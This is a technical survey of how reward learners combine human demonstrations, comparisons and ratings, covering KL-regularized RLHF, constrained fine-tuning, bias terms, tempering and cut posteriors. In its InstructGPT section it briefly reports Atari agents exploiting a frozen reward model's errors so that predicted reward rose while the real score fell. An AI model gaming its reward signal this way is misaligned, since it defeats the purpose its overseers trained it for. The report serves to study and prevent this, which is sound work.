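The conflict returns when the learner trains the policy on the reward. If a driver follows closely but wants a larger gap as a passenger, the policy starts out following closely, and the reward model gives that behavior a low score. The more strongly training ties the policy to the demonstrations, the less it moves toward a larger gap.

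### An early version in Atari games

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained agents to play nine video games without seeing the score. Their method has four steps:

1. The agent learns to imitate an expert from three to nine recorded episodes.
2. The agent plays, and an annotator compares pairs of clips from its play, each about 1.7 seconds long.
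3. The learner fits a reward model to the comparisons, using the Bradley-Terry formula.
4. The agent trains on the learned reward while the annotator compares clips of its new behavior, and the learner keeps updating the reward model.

The demonstrations keep their influence during the fourth step. The agent learns from a replay buffer, a store of past moves that drops the agent's oldest moves when it is full but keeps the expert's. An extra loss pushes the estimated long-run value of the expert's move above that of every other move by a margin of 1. The researchers scaled the learned reward to a standard deviation of 0.05 per step, so the margin equals 20 standard deviations. The margin and the reward scale together act as another hidden weight on the demonstrations, though the expert's move does not always end up with the highest value, because long-run values add up rewards over many steps.

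In most runs, a simulated oracle made the comparisons from the true game score. A full run used 6,800 comparisons, which would take a person about nine hours. The table shows average scores for the six games that earlier work had also used.

| Game | Expert | Comparisons only | Demonstrations and comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
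| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 |

The agents in the last column also trained on automatic comparisons, which rank clips of the expert above clips of the agent's early play. The demonstrations therefore train the reward model as well as the policy.

Demonstrations helped most in games where a beginner rarely scores. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents trained on comparisons alone made no progress, but agents with demonstrations and automatic comparisons averaged 3,000 and 52,000 points. In Q*bert, about 1,100 comparisons with demonstrations worked better than 6,800 without them. Even a fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single episode, made a clear difference.

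Adding comparisons to demonstrations also helped a lot, beating pure imitation in at least seven of the nine games. The clear exception was Private Eye, where adding comparisons made performance much worse unless the learner also used automatic comparisons.

In the racing game Enduro, the expert played poorly. Agents trained without demonstrations scored more than twice as much as the expert, and adding demonstrations lowered their scores. More comparisons raised the score only when the agent had no demonstrations. Phasing out the imitation loss during training improved results in Enduro but hurt them in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, so the right weight for the demonstrations depended on the game. A learner could look for a poor expert by checking whether the reward model scores the agent's play above the expert's, but this method does not use that check to adjust the imitation loss.

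The automatic comparisons had a similar problem in Breakout. The expert never used the best strategy, which is to tunnel through the wall of bricks and bounce the ball behind it. Ranking the expert's clips above the agent's therefore lowered performance.

Ibarz and colleagues also replaced the oracle with human contractors, and scores fell clearly in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, even though the demonstrations stayed in training. In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotator penalized deaths, which the game score ignores, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, the annotator cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. Mistakes explain part of the drop in Montezuma's Revenge, but the comparisons also implied a different reward from the one the expert was presumably playing for.

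### The standard pipeline for language models

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, divided the feedback in a similar way to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They first trained GPT-3 to imitate human-written answers to about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked the model's answers to about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers fitted a reward model to the rankings. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train the imitating model to earn a high reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the original imitating model, which served as the reference policy.

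Labelers preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a model trained only on demonstrations 73% of the time, so training on comparisons improved the answers substantially. This does not test how the pipeline handles conflicting feedback, because one team of 40 contractors supplied most of the feedback under one project's guidance.

Unlike the Atari agents, the policy in this pipeline usually trains on a fixed reward model. When Ibarz and colleagues froze a trained reward model and trained new agents on it, agents in three games learned to exploit its errors, so the predicted reward rose while the game score fell. If comparisons continue during training, an annotator can mark such behavior as bad.

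Penalizing the policy for moving away from the reference policy reduces the risk that it will produce answers the reward model scores unreliably. Most of the comparisons for InstructGPT involved answers from models trained on demonstrations, so the reward model had the most evidence about answers of that kind. But the penalty also determines how much the demonstrations influence the final policy, so a developer who strengthens it because the reward model is unreliable will also preserve more of the demonstrators' habits, including bad ones.

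### The KL weight as an exchange rate

The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For a given prompt, let π₀(y) be the probability that the reference policy gives answer y, and π(y) the probability under the new policy. Training tries to maximize

J(π) = Σ π(y) · r(y) − λ · Σ π(y) · log(π(y) / π₀(y))

where both sums run over all answers. The first sum is the expected reward, the second is the KL divergence, and λ is the KL weight.

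*Learning When to Think* (2026) derives the best policy by calculus. The probabilities must sum to one, so the derivation adds a multiplier c for that constraint and sets the derivative for each answer to zero:

r(y) − λ · (log(π(y) / π₀(y)) + 1) + c = 0

Since λ and c are the same for every answer, log(π(y) / π₀(y)) must equal r(y)/λ plus a constant. Taking exponentials gives

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/λ) / Z

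where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) reaches the same result by rewriting the objective as λ · log Z minus λ times the KL divergence from π to π*. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so no other policy can do as well.

For two answers, the formula multiplies the reference policy's odds by exp(reward gap / λ). Suppose the reference policy gives answer A with 90% probability and answer B with 10%, and the reward model scores B 1 point higher than A.

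| λ | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89% | 11% |
| 1 | 77% | 23% |
| 0.46 | about 50% | about 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.04% | 99.96% |

The demonstrations and the reward model are the same in every row, so only λ determines which source prevails. The answers tie when λ · log(9) equals the reward gap, which happens at a λ of about 0.46. λ converts a difference in log-probability under the reference policy into an amount of reward. If the reference policy favored A by 99 to 1, B would need a reward advantage of 4.6λ to tie, compared with 2.2λ here.

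The effect of λ depends on the scale of the reward. Doubling every reward while leaving λ alone changes the policy in the same way as halving λ. When the reward model uses the Bradley-Terry formula with β = 1, a reward gap of 1 in B's favor means that people prefer B 73% of the time. At λ = 1, the final odds for A are the demonstration odds for A (9 to 1) divided by the preference odds for B (2.7 to 1). At λ = 0.1, the formula raises the preference odds to the tenth power, so a fairly mild preference becomes near certainty.

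Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the optimum as a posterior, with the reference policy as the prior and exp(r(y)/λ) in place of the likelihood. They also explain that the penalty matters even if the reward is perfect, because without it the best policy would give only the highest-scoring answer, however good the others were. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the same formula applies when the reward comes from an automatic correctness check instead of human comparisons.

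The analogy with Bayes' rule is limited in a way that matters for conflicts, because the formula doesn't account for how much evidence supports the reference policy's probabilities. A reference policy that gives A 90% of the time has the same effect whether it learned this from ten demonstrations or ten thousand.

### Staying close to the expert

A KL penalty makes it costly to leave the reference policy, but a large enough reward can justify the cost. Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi (2025), in *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, set a hard boundary instead. Their algorithm, BRIDGE, works in three steps:

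1. It trains a policy to copy the expert, which researchers call behavioral cloning, and estimates from the same data how actions change the environment.
2. It keeps only policies that produce a similar distribution of trajectories to the cloned policy. The allowed distance shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations.
3. It repeatedly picks two of the remaining policies, asks for a comparison of one trajectory from each, and discards policies that the answers rule out.

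Within the boundary, only the comparisons decide which policy wins. Outside it, no comparison can bring a policy back.

Macuglia and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the total regret after T rounds of comparisons is at most of the order of

√T · √log(1 + T/n) + √T / √(n · γ)

ignoring constants and some logarithmic factors. Here γ is the smallest probability with which the expert takes any action in any situation, among those that occur at all. For example, with T = 100 and γ = 0.01, the expression falls from about 18 with 100 demonstrations to about 2 with 10,000.

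The theorem assumes that the demonstrations come from a policy that is optimal under the same reward that produces the comparisons, so the two sources can disagree only by chance. The bound goes to zero with unlimited demonstrations, but in that case copying the expert would be enough anyway. The result shows that good demonstrations reduce the need for comparisons, but it leaves open whether comparisons can correct a flawed expert.

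If the expert is consistently biased, more demonstrations can make BRIDGE worse. The boundary tightens around what the expert does and eventually excludes the policy the person would prefer. The learner then loses at least a fixed amount of reward per round, so total regret grows in proportion to T instead of √T. More comparisons cannot fix this, because the boundary depends only on the demonstrations. If the data included enough hours of close following, the learner could never choose the larger gap that the driver wants as a passenger.

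The experiments covered two small discrete worlds and two simulated robots, with 2 to 30 demonstrations and comparisons generated from the true reward. In all four, BRIDGE had lower cumulative regret than cloning alone or comparisons alone. For the robots, the candidate policies were noisy copies of the cloned policy, so those tests involved little search for very different ways to do the task.

When the researchers made the boundary too tight for a simulated robot arm, it excluded good policies and regret rose. In a grid world, they simulated an imperfect expert by replacing some of the expert's actions with random ones. With 1,000 demonstrations, 8% of the candidate policies stayed inside the boundary when the data were clean, 66% when a tenth of the actions were random, and 95% when a fifth were. Random errors therefore loosened the boundary, which is fairly safe. A consistent bias probably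 would not loosen it, because the demonstrations would be as orderly as a perfect expert's, but the experiments did not test this.

### Learning the reward and the policy together

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024) argue in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment* that the standard pipeline wastes information by keeping demonstrations out of the reward model. Their analysis also shows that demonstrations still contribute a reward through the reference policy. A reference policy that matches how often each answer appears in the demonstrations has an implicit reward, λ · log π₀(y), and the final policy is exactly the one that would result from adding this implicit reward to the learned one. However, this sum ignores how much data each source provided.

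Their alternative, a joint method, fits one reward to both sources and weights each by its amount of data. Suppose that 90% of demonstrations show A and that 73 of 100 comparisons favor B. At λ = 1, the standard pipeline gives A 77% of the time, however many demonstrations there are. If A and B are the only possible answers, the joint method pools the demonstration and comparison counts. It gives A 84% of the time with 1,000 demonstrations, 59% with 100 and 33% with ten.

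Li and colleagues use similar examples to argue that joint learning is more accurate. In one, two answers are equally good, 100 demonstrations split evenly between them, and six of ten comparisons happen to favor the first. The standard pipeline gives the first answer 60% of the time and the joint method 51%, which is closer to the true 50%. This shows that the joint method is less sensitive to chance in a small dataset. But any policy earns the same reward when the answers are equally good, so the example does not show that joint learning improves behavior. Pooling also lets a biased source dominate the result by supplying more data, as with Alice's repeated bookings.

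For larger problems, the method alternates between two steps. It first improves the policy on the current reward, with a KL penalty. It then adjusts the reward so that demonstrations score higher than the policy's own outputs and preferred answers score higher than rejected ones. A coefficient w sets the weight of the demonstrations in the second step. When w = 0, the method reduces to fitting a reward to comparisons and then training a policy on it.

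The researchers tested this on a language model with a billion parameters. With 10,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons, a separate reward model gave the joint method an average score of 1.17 and the standard pipeline 0.71. With 10,000 comparisons, the scores were 1.19 and 0.90. Joint learning helped more when there were fewer comparisons. The demonstrations were answers that people had already preferred in the same dataset, so the two sources were unlikely to conflict.

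In a test with a seven-billion-parameter model, adding demonstrations raised the reward model's RewardBench score from 71.2 to 72.6. Almost all the gain came from reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 69% to 77%. A simpler variant of the method, which trains the policy directly without a separate reward model, averaged 63.5% on six other benchmarks with a demonstration weight of w = 0.01 and 64.3% with w = 0.0001. Direct preference optimization, a standard method equivalent to this variant with w = 0, averaged 63.2%. The smaller weight seemed to help more than the larger one, though differences of about one point are weak evidence.

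The three simulated robot tasks were closer to a real mismatch between sources. The demonstrations came from a strong agent, while the comparisons covered only weak and middling behavior. The standard pipeline started from a good cloned policy but failed to improve on it, probably because its reward model had never been trained on behavior that good. The joint method started from a random policy and ended up performing much better than the standard pipeline. LEOPARD likewise outperformed a baseline that used demonstrations first and comparisons second. Giving the demonstrations extra influence was justified in the robot tasks, but would probably have hurt performance in Enduro.

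### Starting policies that leave room for improvement

Under the KL formula, if the reference policy gives an answer zero probability, the final policy does too, whatever the answer's reward. An answer with a tiny probability causes a similar problem in practice, because reinforcement learning can reward only answers the policy samples.

Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, show that ordinary cloning can cause this failure. With few demonstrations, a cloned policy may never take an action that the expert takes only occasionally, even if that action is necessary to match the expert. They prove that in some tasks, later training that relies on the cloned policy's own attempts cannot recover from this. Adding random actions everywhere would fix the problem but also spoil behavior the policy had learned well from the demonstrations.

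Their solution adds variety only where the demonstrations leave doubt. If the expert faced a situation N times and took a given action k times, ordinary cloning gives that action probability k/N. With m possible actions, all equally plausible at the start, the posterior average is

(k + 1) / (N + m)

The method mixes a policy based on this average with the cloned policy. The mixture provably keeps the same performance guarantee as cloning, up to a constant factor, and covers the expert's possible actions nearly as well as any policy with that guarantee could.

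Unlike ordinary cloning, the posterior average also makes the reference policy stronger as the number of demonstrations grows. Suppose there are two actions and the expert always chose A. After three demonstrations, the posterior average gives B a probability of 20%, so B needs a reward advantage of about 1.4λ to tie with A. After 300 demonstrations, B's probability is 0.3% and it needs about 5.7λ. Ordinary cloning gives B zero probability in both cases, so no reward advantage is enough. Mixing in the cloned policy lowers B's probability below these figures, but not to zero.

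For robots with continuous movements, the researchers train an ensemble of networks on resampled demonstrations, then add noise to the demonstrated actions, adding more where the networks disagree. Across 16 simulated tasks, this barely changed the success rate before further training (23.5%, versus 22.2% for ordinary cloning). They then used 2,000 practice attempts per task to learn which actions lead to success, and had the robot choose the best of several actions that its policy proposed. Success rose to 63% with the new starting policy and 36% with the cloned one. A starting policy trained with the same amount of noise everywhere reached 48%.

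On a real robot arm with ten demonstrations, the new policy put a toy corn cob in a pot in 13 of 20 attempts after 100 practice runs, compared with 5 of 20 for the cloned policy. In all these tests, the later training used a signal of success or failure instead of human comparisons. The problem of missing actions should be the same with a reward learned from comparisons, but the benefit could be smaller, because a more varied policy is also more likely to try actions that the reward model scores wrongly. The method adds less variety as demonstrations accumulate, so it leaves little room to correct a mistake that an expert repeats hundreds of times.

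## Learning a bias term for each source

A source is noisy if its errors vary from one report to the next, and biased if they go in the same direction every time. More data averages out noise but makes a learner more confident in a biased answer. Lowering β slows this but doesn't stop it. At β = 1, five impulsive bookings were enough to make the assistant 95% sure that Alice cares mostly about money, despite her one comparison. With β = 0.1 for the bookings, it takes 29 of them to reach the same confidence.

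Averaging over many people doesn't remove a bias they share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes this argument about distressed annotators. If shared working conditions push their judgments in the same direction, the errors don't cancel, and the bias can pass into the reward model. The paper's numbers are illustrative, so the size of the effect in practice is unknown.

The alternative is to give each source's bias its own term in the model, estimate it and subtract it.

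### What two sources can identify

Suppose each report from source m about a behavior with reward r has the form

report = r + b_m + noise

where b_m is the source's offset and the noise averages zero. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) uses a similar model for annotators who estimate how some group would judge a text. It splits the offset into a wrong picture of who is in the group and a mistake in turning that picture into a score.

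With enough reports from two sources, the learner can estimate r + b_1 and r + b_2 accurately, and subtracting one from the other gives b_1 − b_2, the difference between the sources' offsets. It cannot determine r or which source is wrong, because adding 1 to r and subtracting 1 from both offsets leaves every report unchanged. A third source doesn't solve this, since it adds another unknown offset.

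A prior on the offsets does produce an answer. Say the sources report 2 and 6, with negligible noise. The learner has no prior opinion about r, but it expects both offsets to be around zero, with a standard deviation of 1 for the first source and 3 for the second. It then weights each report by one over the variance of its offset:

(2/1² + 6/3²) / (1/1² + 1/3²) = 2.4

The estimate of 2.4 implies an offset of −0.4 for the first source and 3.6 for the second. If the sources repeat their reports a thousand times, the estimate and its standard deviation of 0.95 stay the same. The table shows the results when each report also has noise with a standard deviation of 2, and the first source's reports average 2 and the second's average 6.

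| Reports per source | Estimate without offsets | Estimate with offsets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 ± 1.4 | 3.1 ± 1.9 |
| 4 | 4.0 ± 0.7 | 2.7 ± 1.3 |
| 100 | 4.0 ± 0.1 | 2.4 ± 1.0 |

The offsets also limit how much a source's influence grows with its number of reports. With one report from the first source and 100 from the second, the estimate is 5.96 without offsets and 3.4 with them. But the estimate depends heavily on the assumed spreads. Swapping the spreads moves it from 2.4 to 5.6, and no number of further reports would show which assumption was right.

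A constant offset does not affect comparisons or demonstrations, because it cancels when the learner compares one reward with another. For these types of feedback, the offset has to vary with the behavior, e.g. as a bonus for every dollar saved. The learner can then estimate how the bonus differs between sources, but not how much of it reflects what the person wants. A related problem arises when annotators have different preferences. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise comparisons alone cannot identify the mix of preferences, and that identifying it requires rankings of three or more answers.

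The missing information has to come from somewhere else.

### A trusted subset

If the first source is known to be unbiased, then the reward is 2 and the second source's offset is 4, so the learner can subtract 4 wherever it has only the second source. The trusted source therefore needs to cover only some of the items. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes an estimator that corrects AI labels with a sample of human ones and stays valid however biased the AI is. The estimator requires every item to have a known, nonzero chance of getting a human label. If people label only the easy cases, the bias measured there may not carry over to the rest.

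Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, applied this idea to language models that judge other models' answers. They modeled the judge's score as a multiple of the human score plus a weighted sum of features such as length and tone, then fit the weights using human labels. Even without the features, 20 to 320 human labels were enough to improve the judges' predictions of human ratings.

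On two datasets, all six AI judges scored longer answers lower than people did. Developers often correct AI judges for favoring length too much, and that correction could move these judges further from human opinion. The method measures bias only relative to the people who supplied the labels, so if those people overrate long answers, their bias becomes part of the "true" reward.

### Calibration tasks

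The learner can also measure a person's bias on tasks for which it already has the right answer. Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues (2022) did this in *MIND MELD* for corrections in a driving simulator. While the car drives itself, the person turns a wheel to show how it should steer. Some people turn too far or not far enough, and some react too early or too late.

In the calibration tasks, participants corrected prerecorded drives for which planning software had computed the right steering angle at every moment. A network learned to predict the difference between the participant's angle and the right one at each moment. Its inputs were the participant's steering around that moment and a few numbers summarizing their style.

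The researchers trained the network on 76 people. Another 42 did the calibration tasks and then taught the car to reach a goal on a new course. The network improved this second group's calibration corrections by 38%, and the car reached the goal 2.1 times as often as with DAgger, a standard method that uses people's corrections as given. The advantage was larger for people who reacted late. This is good evidence that a learned correction works with real people, but the study didn't test a single correction for everyone, so it doesn't show how much personalizing the correction added. A follow-up, *Reciprocal MIND MELD* (Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and Gombolay, 2023), proposed that the robot teach people to give better demonstrations.

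The approach needs tasks with a single right answer. Schrum, Hedlund and Gombolay (2021) acknowledge this in the pilot study in *Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings*, where they note that one driver may want the scenic route and another the fastest. A correction trained on the fastest route would treat a preference for the scenic route as an error. The approach is much better suited to correcting clumsy steering than to handling a driver who follows closely but wants a larger gap as a passenger.

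### A prior on the size of the bias

With many raters, a learner can estimate from the data how widely their offsets vary. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, models each person's rating as a · r + b plus noise, where the slope a and offset b belong to that person and r comes from a shared reward model. Like cutpoints, these terms correct for how people use the scale. Raj fits a line to each person's ratings and then pulls it toward the average line. The weight on the person's own fit is

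τ² / (τ² + V)

where τ² is the variance between raters and V is the uncertainty of that person's fit. Someone with few ratings therefore stays close to the average.

For new ratings from 0 to 100 by 1,394 PRISM participants, predictions from a single line for everyone had a typical error of 25.5 points. Adjusting the line for each person reduced this to 23.3, mostly because of the offsets. The method needed at least five ratings per person, and with about three it did worse than the single line.

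Raj also proves that the correction never changes which of two answers scores higher for a given person, as long as the slope is positive. The correction therefore cannot resolve a case where someone's ratings favor one answer and their comparisons favor the other. It also treats the average rater as the standard, so a bias that everyone shares stays in the reward. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) similarly gives each expert an offset and a slope when it combines clinicians' judgments, because some clinicians are stricter than others.

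### A model of where the bias comes from

A structural model describes the process that produces the error. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 10% chance that Alice books the cheapest flight out of habit, whatever she wants. The likelihood of five such bookings is then

0.1 + 0.9 × P(booking | w)⁵

which cannot fall below 0.1 for any w. After five bookings and the one comparison, the assistant puts 67% on w = 0.9 and 0.2% on w = 0.1, almost the same as from the comparison alone. Even a small prior chance of a lasting habit can stop repeated bookings from overwhelming other evidence.

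A person may also choose a worse option because they overlooked a better one. Freedman and colleagues generated 24 random cases for each class of choice-set error and measured regret relative to a learner with the right choice set. When the person had considered the best option, a learner that assumed too few options tended to be overconfident and one that assumed too many tended to be underconfident, but mean regret was near zero in both cases. When the person had overlooked the best option, mean regret was 0.23 if the assumed set included everything the person had considered, and 2.06 if it left out some of those options.

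Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest assuming a large choice set. This assumption avoids the worst cases but can still go wrong. In one test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, and so demonstrated a long route through lava. The learner assumed the person had also considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava by stopping elsewhere, so it inferred a badly wrong reward, with a regret of 0.67.

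For chatbots, the bias is usually modeled as an offset that depends on length. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) splits the reward into a quality part and a part proportional to length. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) lets the offset be any function of length. A small network predicts the reward from length alone, and the reward model is then trained to fit the comparisons while staying uncorrelated with that prediction. In one model, the learned bias rose steeply up to about 100 tokens (word pieces) and then flattened.

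With a seven-billion-parameter reward model, accuracy rose from 57% to 66% on pairs where people preferred the shorter answer, but fell from 81% to 74% where they preferred the longer one. Overall accuracy barely changed. When the reward model picked the best of eight answers, its length-adjusted win rate rose from 68% to 73%, compared with 69% with a linear penalty. But the length adjustment also assumes that a preference for length is an error. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people may really want longer answers, in which case the method removes part of the true reward.

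*One Bias After Another* (2026) warns that existing length corrections often overcorrect. It uses math questions, where a correct answer can be short or long, and aims only to stop length from changing the reward between equally correct answers. This is a better target because the test separates length from quality. Other methods remove surface biases without fitting an offset during training. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) corrects for cues such as length and exclamation marks when the reward model is used, and *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reweights the training pairs.

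### Learning the bias from behavior alone

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a learner can't skip these assumptions and work out both the reward and the bias from behavior alone, however much it observes. They describe a person as a reward plus a planner, which turns the reward into actions. For any behavior and any reward, some planner would produce that behavior from that reward. Alice's bookings fit a person who wants cheap flights and plans well, but they fit equally well with a person who hates cheap flights and always picks the worst option, or with one who wants nothing and books by reflex.

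Preferring simple explanations doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the reward and the planner. The reflex explanation is about as short as possible, since it needs little more than a description of the behavior. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to the length. This part of the argument is only semi-formal, because it depends on a "reasonable" programming language. Adding a second feedback type would not avoid the result, since answering a comparison is also behavior.

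In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested whether biases could be learned with a few added assumptions. They trained a network to imitate how simulated people plan in a grid world, then searched for the reward that would make the network reproduce each person's behavior. One version was given the reward for 7,000 of its 8,000 examples. The other was given no rewards but started from a network trained to plan optimally, on the assumption that people's planning is fairly close to optimal.

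The table shows the share of the maximum reward that an agent earned using the inferred reward. Each column is an average over six kinds of simulated people, five of them with a bias such as short-sightedness or overconfidence.

| Model of the person | Without random errors | With random errors |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed optimal | 87% | 47% |
| Assumed Boltzmann | 75% | 85% |
| Learned, with some known rewards | 87% | 92% |
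| Learned, starting from optimal | 87% | 86% |
| Assumed near-optimal, with exact planning | 96% | 48% |

Learning the bias was the safest choice overall. But for people who made no random errors, it was no better than assuming they were optimal, and replacing the network with an exact planner helped more. Shah and colleagues conclude that the network's imprecision outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. Their conclusion holds in the first column but not in the second, where the exact planner did badly because it allowed for too little noise.

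When the learner trained the reward and planner together from a random start, it earned only 3% of the maximum reward, yet it predicted people's actions in new grids better than the versions that found a good reward. This is expected from Armstrong and Mindermann's result, so accurate predictions of behavior are not evidence that a learner has separated bias from reward.

### Offsets for feedback types

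There is decent evidence for offsets for individual raters and for surface features such as length, but almost none for offsets specific to a feedback type. No published study appears to fit a reward learner with separate bias terms for a person's demonstrations, comparisons and ratings and test whether they help. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* gives each of its six types its own choice set and grounding, but no offset. MIND MELD comes close, but it corrects only one feedback type.

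The driving studies suggest that such offsets exist, since people consistently drove less defensively than they wanted to be driven. Given data from many drivers, a learner could estimate the average gap between the two feedback types and how much it varies, but that gap would not show which type was biased, if either.

Assigned rewards would be a good place to start. Ghosal and colleagues already collected the kind of data needed to estimate an offset for each feedback type in their user study, but used it only to fit β.

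## Reducing or blocking the influence of an untrusted source

A bias term is useful when the form of the bias is roughly known. Often, though, a developer only suspects that one source is misleading. Two statistical methods can help in that case: tempering, which reduces the source's weight, and a cut posterior, which stops the source from changing chosen parameters at all. Neither requires a model of the bias, but someone has to decide which source to distrust.

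### Tempering

Tempering raises the likelihood of the untrusted source to a power η between 0 and 1:

posterior(r) ∝ prior(r) × P(trusted feedback | r) × P(untrusted feedback | r)^η

At η = 1 this is ordinary Bayesian updating, and at η = 0 the learner ignores the untrusted source. Values in between discount the amount of data, so at η = 0.1 ten identical bookings count as one. The table shows what happens when Alice's assistant tempers her booking of the cheapest flight and leaves her comparison at full strength, with β = 1 for both.

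| η for the booking | w = 0.1 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.9 | Best flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 96% | 2% | Second cheapest |
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 83% | 16% | Second cheapest |
| 0.1 | 0.2% | 44% | 56% | Second fastest |
| 0 | 0.1% | 33% | 67% | Fastest |

Multiplying a log-likelihood by η is the same as raising the likelihood to the power η, so any coefficient on a source's loss is a tempering weight. Jacob, Murray and colleagues (2017) give the general form in *Better together?*, with a separate power for each source. Several of the reward learners described earlier therefore temper their sources without using the term. Baur and colleagues do this by averaging the loss within each feedback type, and Li and colleagues with their coefficient on demonstrations.

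The usual justification for tempering comes from Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*. They show that the distribution over parameters that minimizes the expected loss on the data plus the KL divergence from the prior is proportional to the prior times exp(−loss). If the loss is the negative log-likelihood, this is Bayes' rule, and multiplying that loss by η gives the tempered posterior. They also show that the divergence must be KL for the learner to reach the same posterior whether it processes the data all at once or one item at a time.

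Bissiri and colleagues regard the result as a valid update of beliefs, but *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (2026) describes such updates as a way to select decision rules, which amounts to belief updating only under log loss. Tempering is a borderline case because it uses the log loss on a different scale, and the tempered probabilities of the four flights no longer sum to one. It seems safer to treat the 56% in the table as a weight for choosing a flight than as the chance that Alice has w = 0.9. These numbers need particular care when a learner asks a question whenever its confidence falls below a threshold.

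### Why a low η differs from a low β

Tempering the booking at η = 0.1 gave almost the same posterior as lowering its β to 0.1, which put 42% on w = 0.5 and 58% on w = 0.9. The two operations are still different. Multiplying β by η gives the likelihood

exp(ηβ · r(c)) / Σ exp(ηβ · r(c′))

and tempering gives

exp(ηβ · r(c)) / (Σ exp(β · r(c′)))^η

The numerators are identical, but lowering β also changes every term in the normalizing sum. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, point out a parallel in regression, where η and the inverse noise variance are interchangeable in the exponent but not in the factor in front of it.

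The difference can change which reward a choice supports. Suppose Alice had booked the second cheapest flight, and the assistant had no other feedback.

| Reading of the booking | w = 0.1 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1, η = 1 | 42% | 55% | 4% |
| β = 1, η = 0.1 | 36% | 36% | 28% |
| β = 0.1, η = 1 | 37% | 34% | 29% |

Lowering β can change which reward best fits a source, which tempering can never do. At full strength, the booking favors w = 0.5, because that is the only one of the three values under which this flight is the best. Tempering flattens the posterior but leaves w = 0.5 the most probable, at 36.5% against 35.5% for the next value. Lowering β makes w = 0.1 the most probable. When choices are nearly random, the fit depends on how much the chosen flight's reward exceeds the average flight's, and that margin is larger at w = 0.1.

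Lowering β and lowering η also lead to different predictions. If Alice has w = 0.1, a learner with β = 1 predicts that she will book the cheapest flight 61% of the time, whatever η it uses to temper her past bookings. With β = 0.1, it predicts 32%. A low β is therefore right if she clicks carelessly. A low η makes more sense if the model describes her choices reasonably well but her bookings aren't fully independent evidence, e.g. because she repeats the last one out of habit.

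A fixed η does not stop a persistent bias, though. At full strength, five impulsive bookings were enough to overwhelm Alice's comparison, and at η = 0.1, 50 bookings have the same effect.

### Cut posteriors

Let T be the trusted feedback and U the untrusted feedback. Let r be the parameters to protect, such as the reward, and θ the other parameters that the model of U needs, such as the size of a bias. Full Bayesian updating gives

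p(r, θ | T, U) = p(r | T, U) · p(θ | U, r)

and the cut posterior is

p_cut(r, θ | T, U) = p(r | T) · p(θ | U, r)

The only change is that the first factor no longer includes U. The learner estimates the reward from the trusted source alone, then uses that estimate, with its remaining uncertainty, to interpret the untrusted source. In Alice's case, the learner would infer what she wants from her comparison and use her bookings only to learn how she books.

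Jacob and colleagues tested the idea on simulated data, with 100 unbiased measurements of a quantity whose true value was 0 and 1,000 measurements biased upward by 1. The model included a bias term, but its prior put the bias at only about 0.1. The unbiased measurements averaged 0.06 and the biased ones averaged 1.04. With these figures, the full posterior puts the quantity at about 0.52 and the bias at 0.47, splitting the disagreement almost evenly. The cut posterior puts the quantity at 0.06 and the bias at 0.89, much closer to the true values.

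Jacob and colleagues then scored the alternatives by the log-probability each gave to the data, where higher is better. For the good measurements, the trusted source alone scored −144.5, the prior −151.4 and the full model −165, so even the prior did better than the full model. For the biased measurements, the full model did better than the cut, scoring −1,423 against −1,443. They recommend choosing the distribution for r by how well it predicts the trusted data, and only then choosing one for θ.

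If the learner needs only the reward, cutting the untrusted source off from the whole reward is the same as deleting it. A cut does more than deletion when the learner also needs θ to predict or interpret the person's later behavior, or when the cut protects only part of the reward. For example, passenger ratings could set the weight on the gap to the car ahead, while driving data set the weight on speed. This keeps errors from the driving data out of the gap weight but may push them into the speed weight, because estimating the speed weight still assumes that the driver was acting on the gap weight. If a driver follows closely even though the gap weight is high, the learner will greatly overestimate how much the driver cares about speed.

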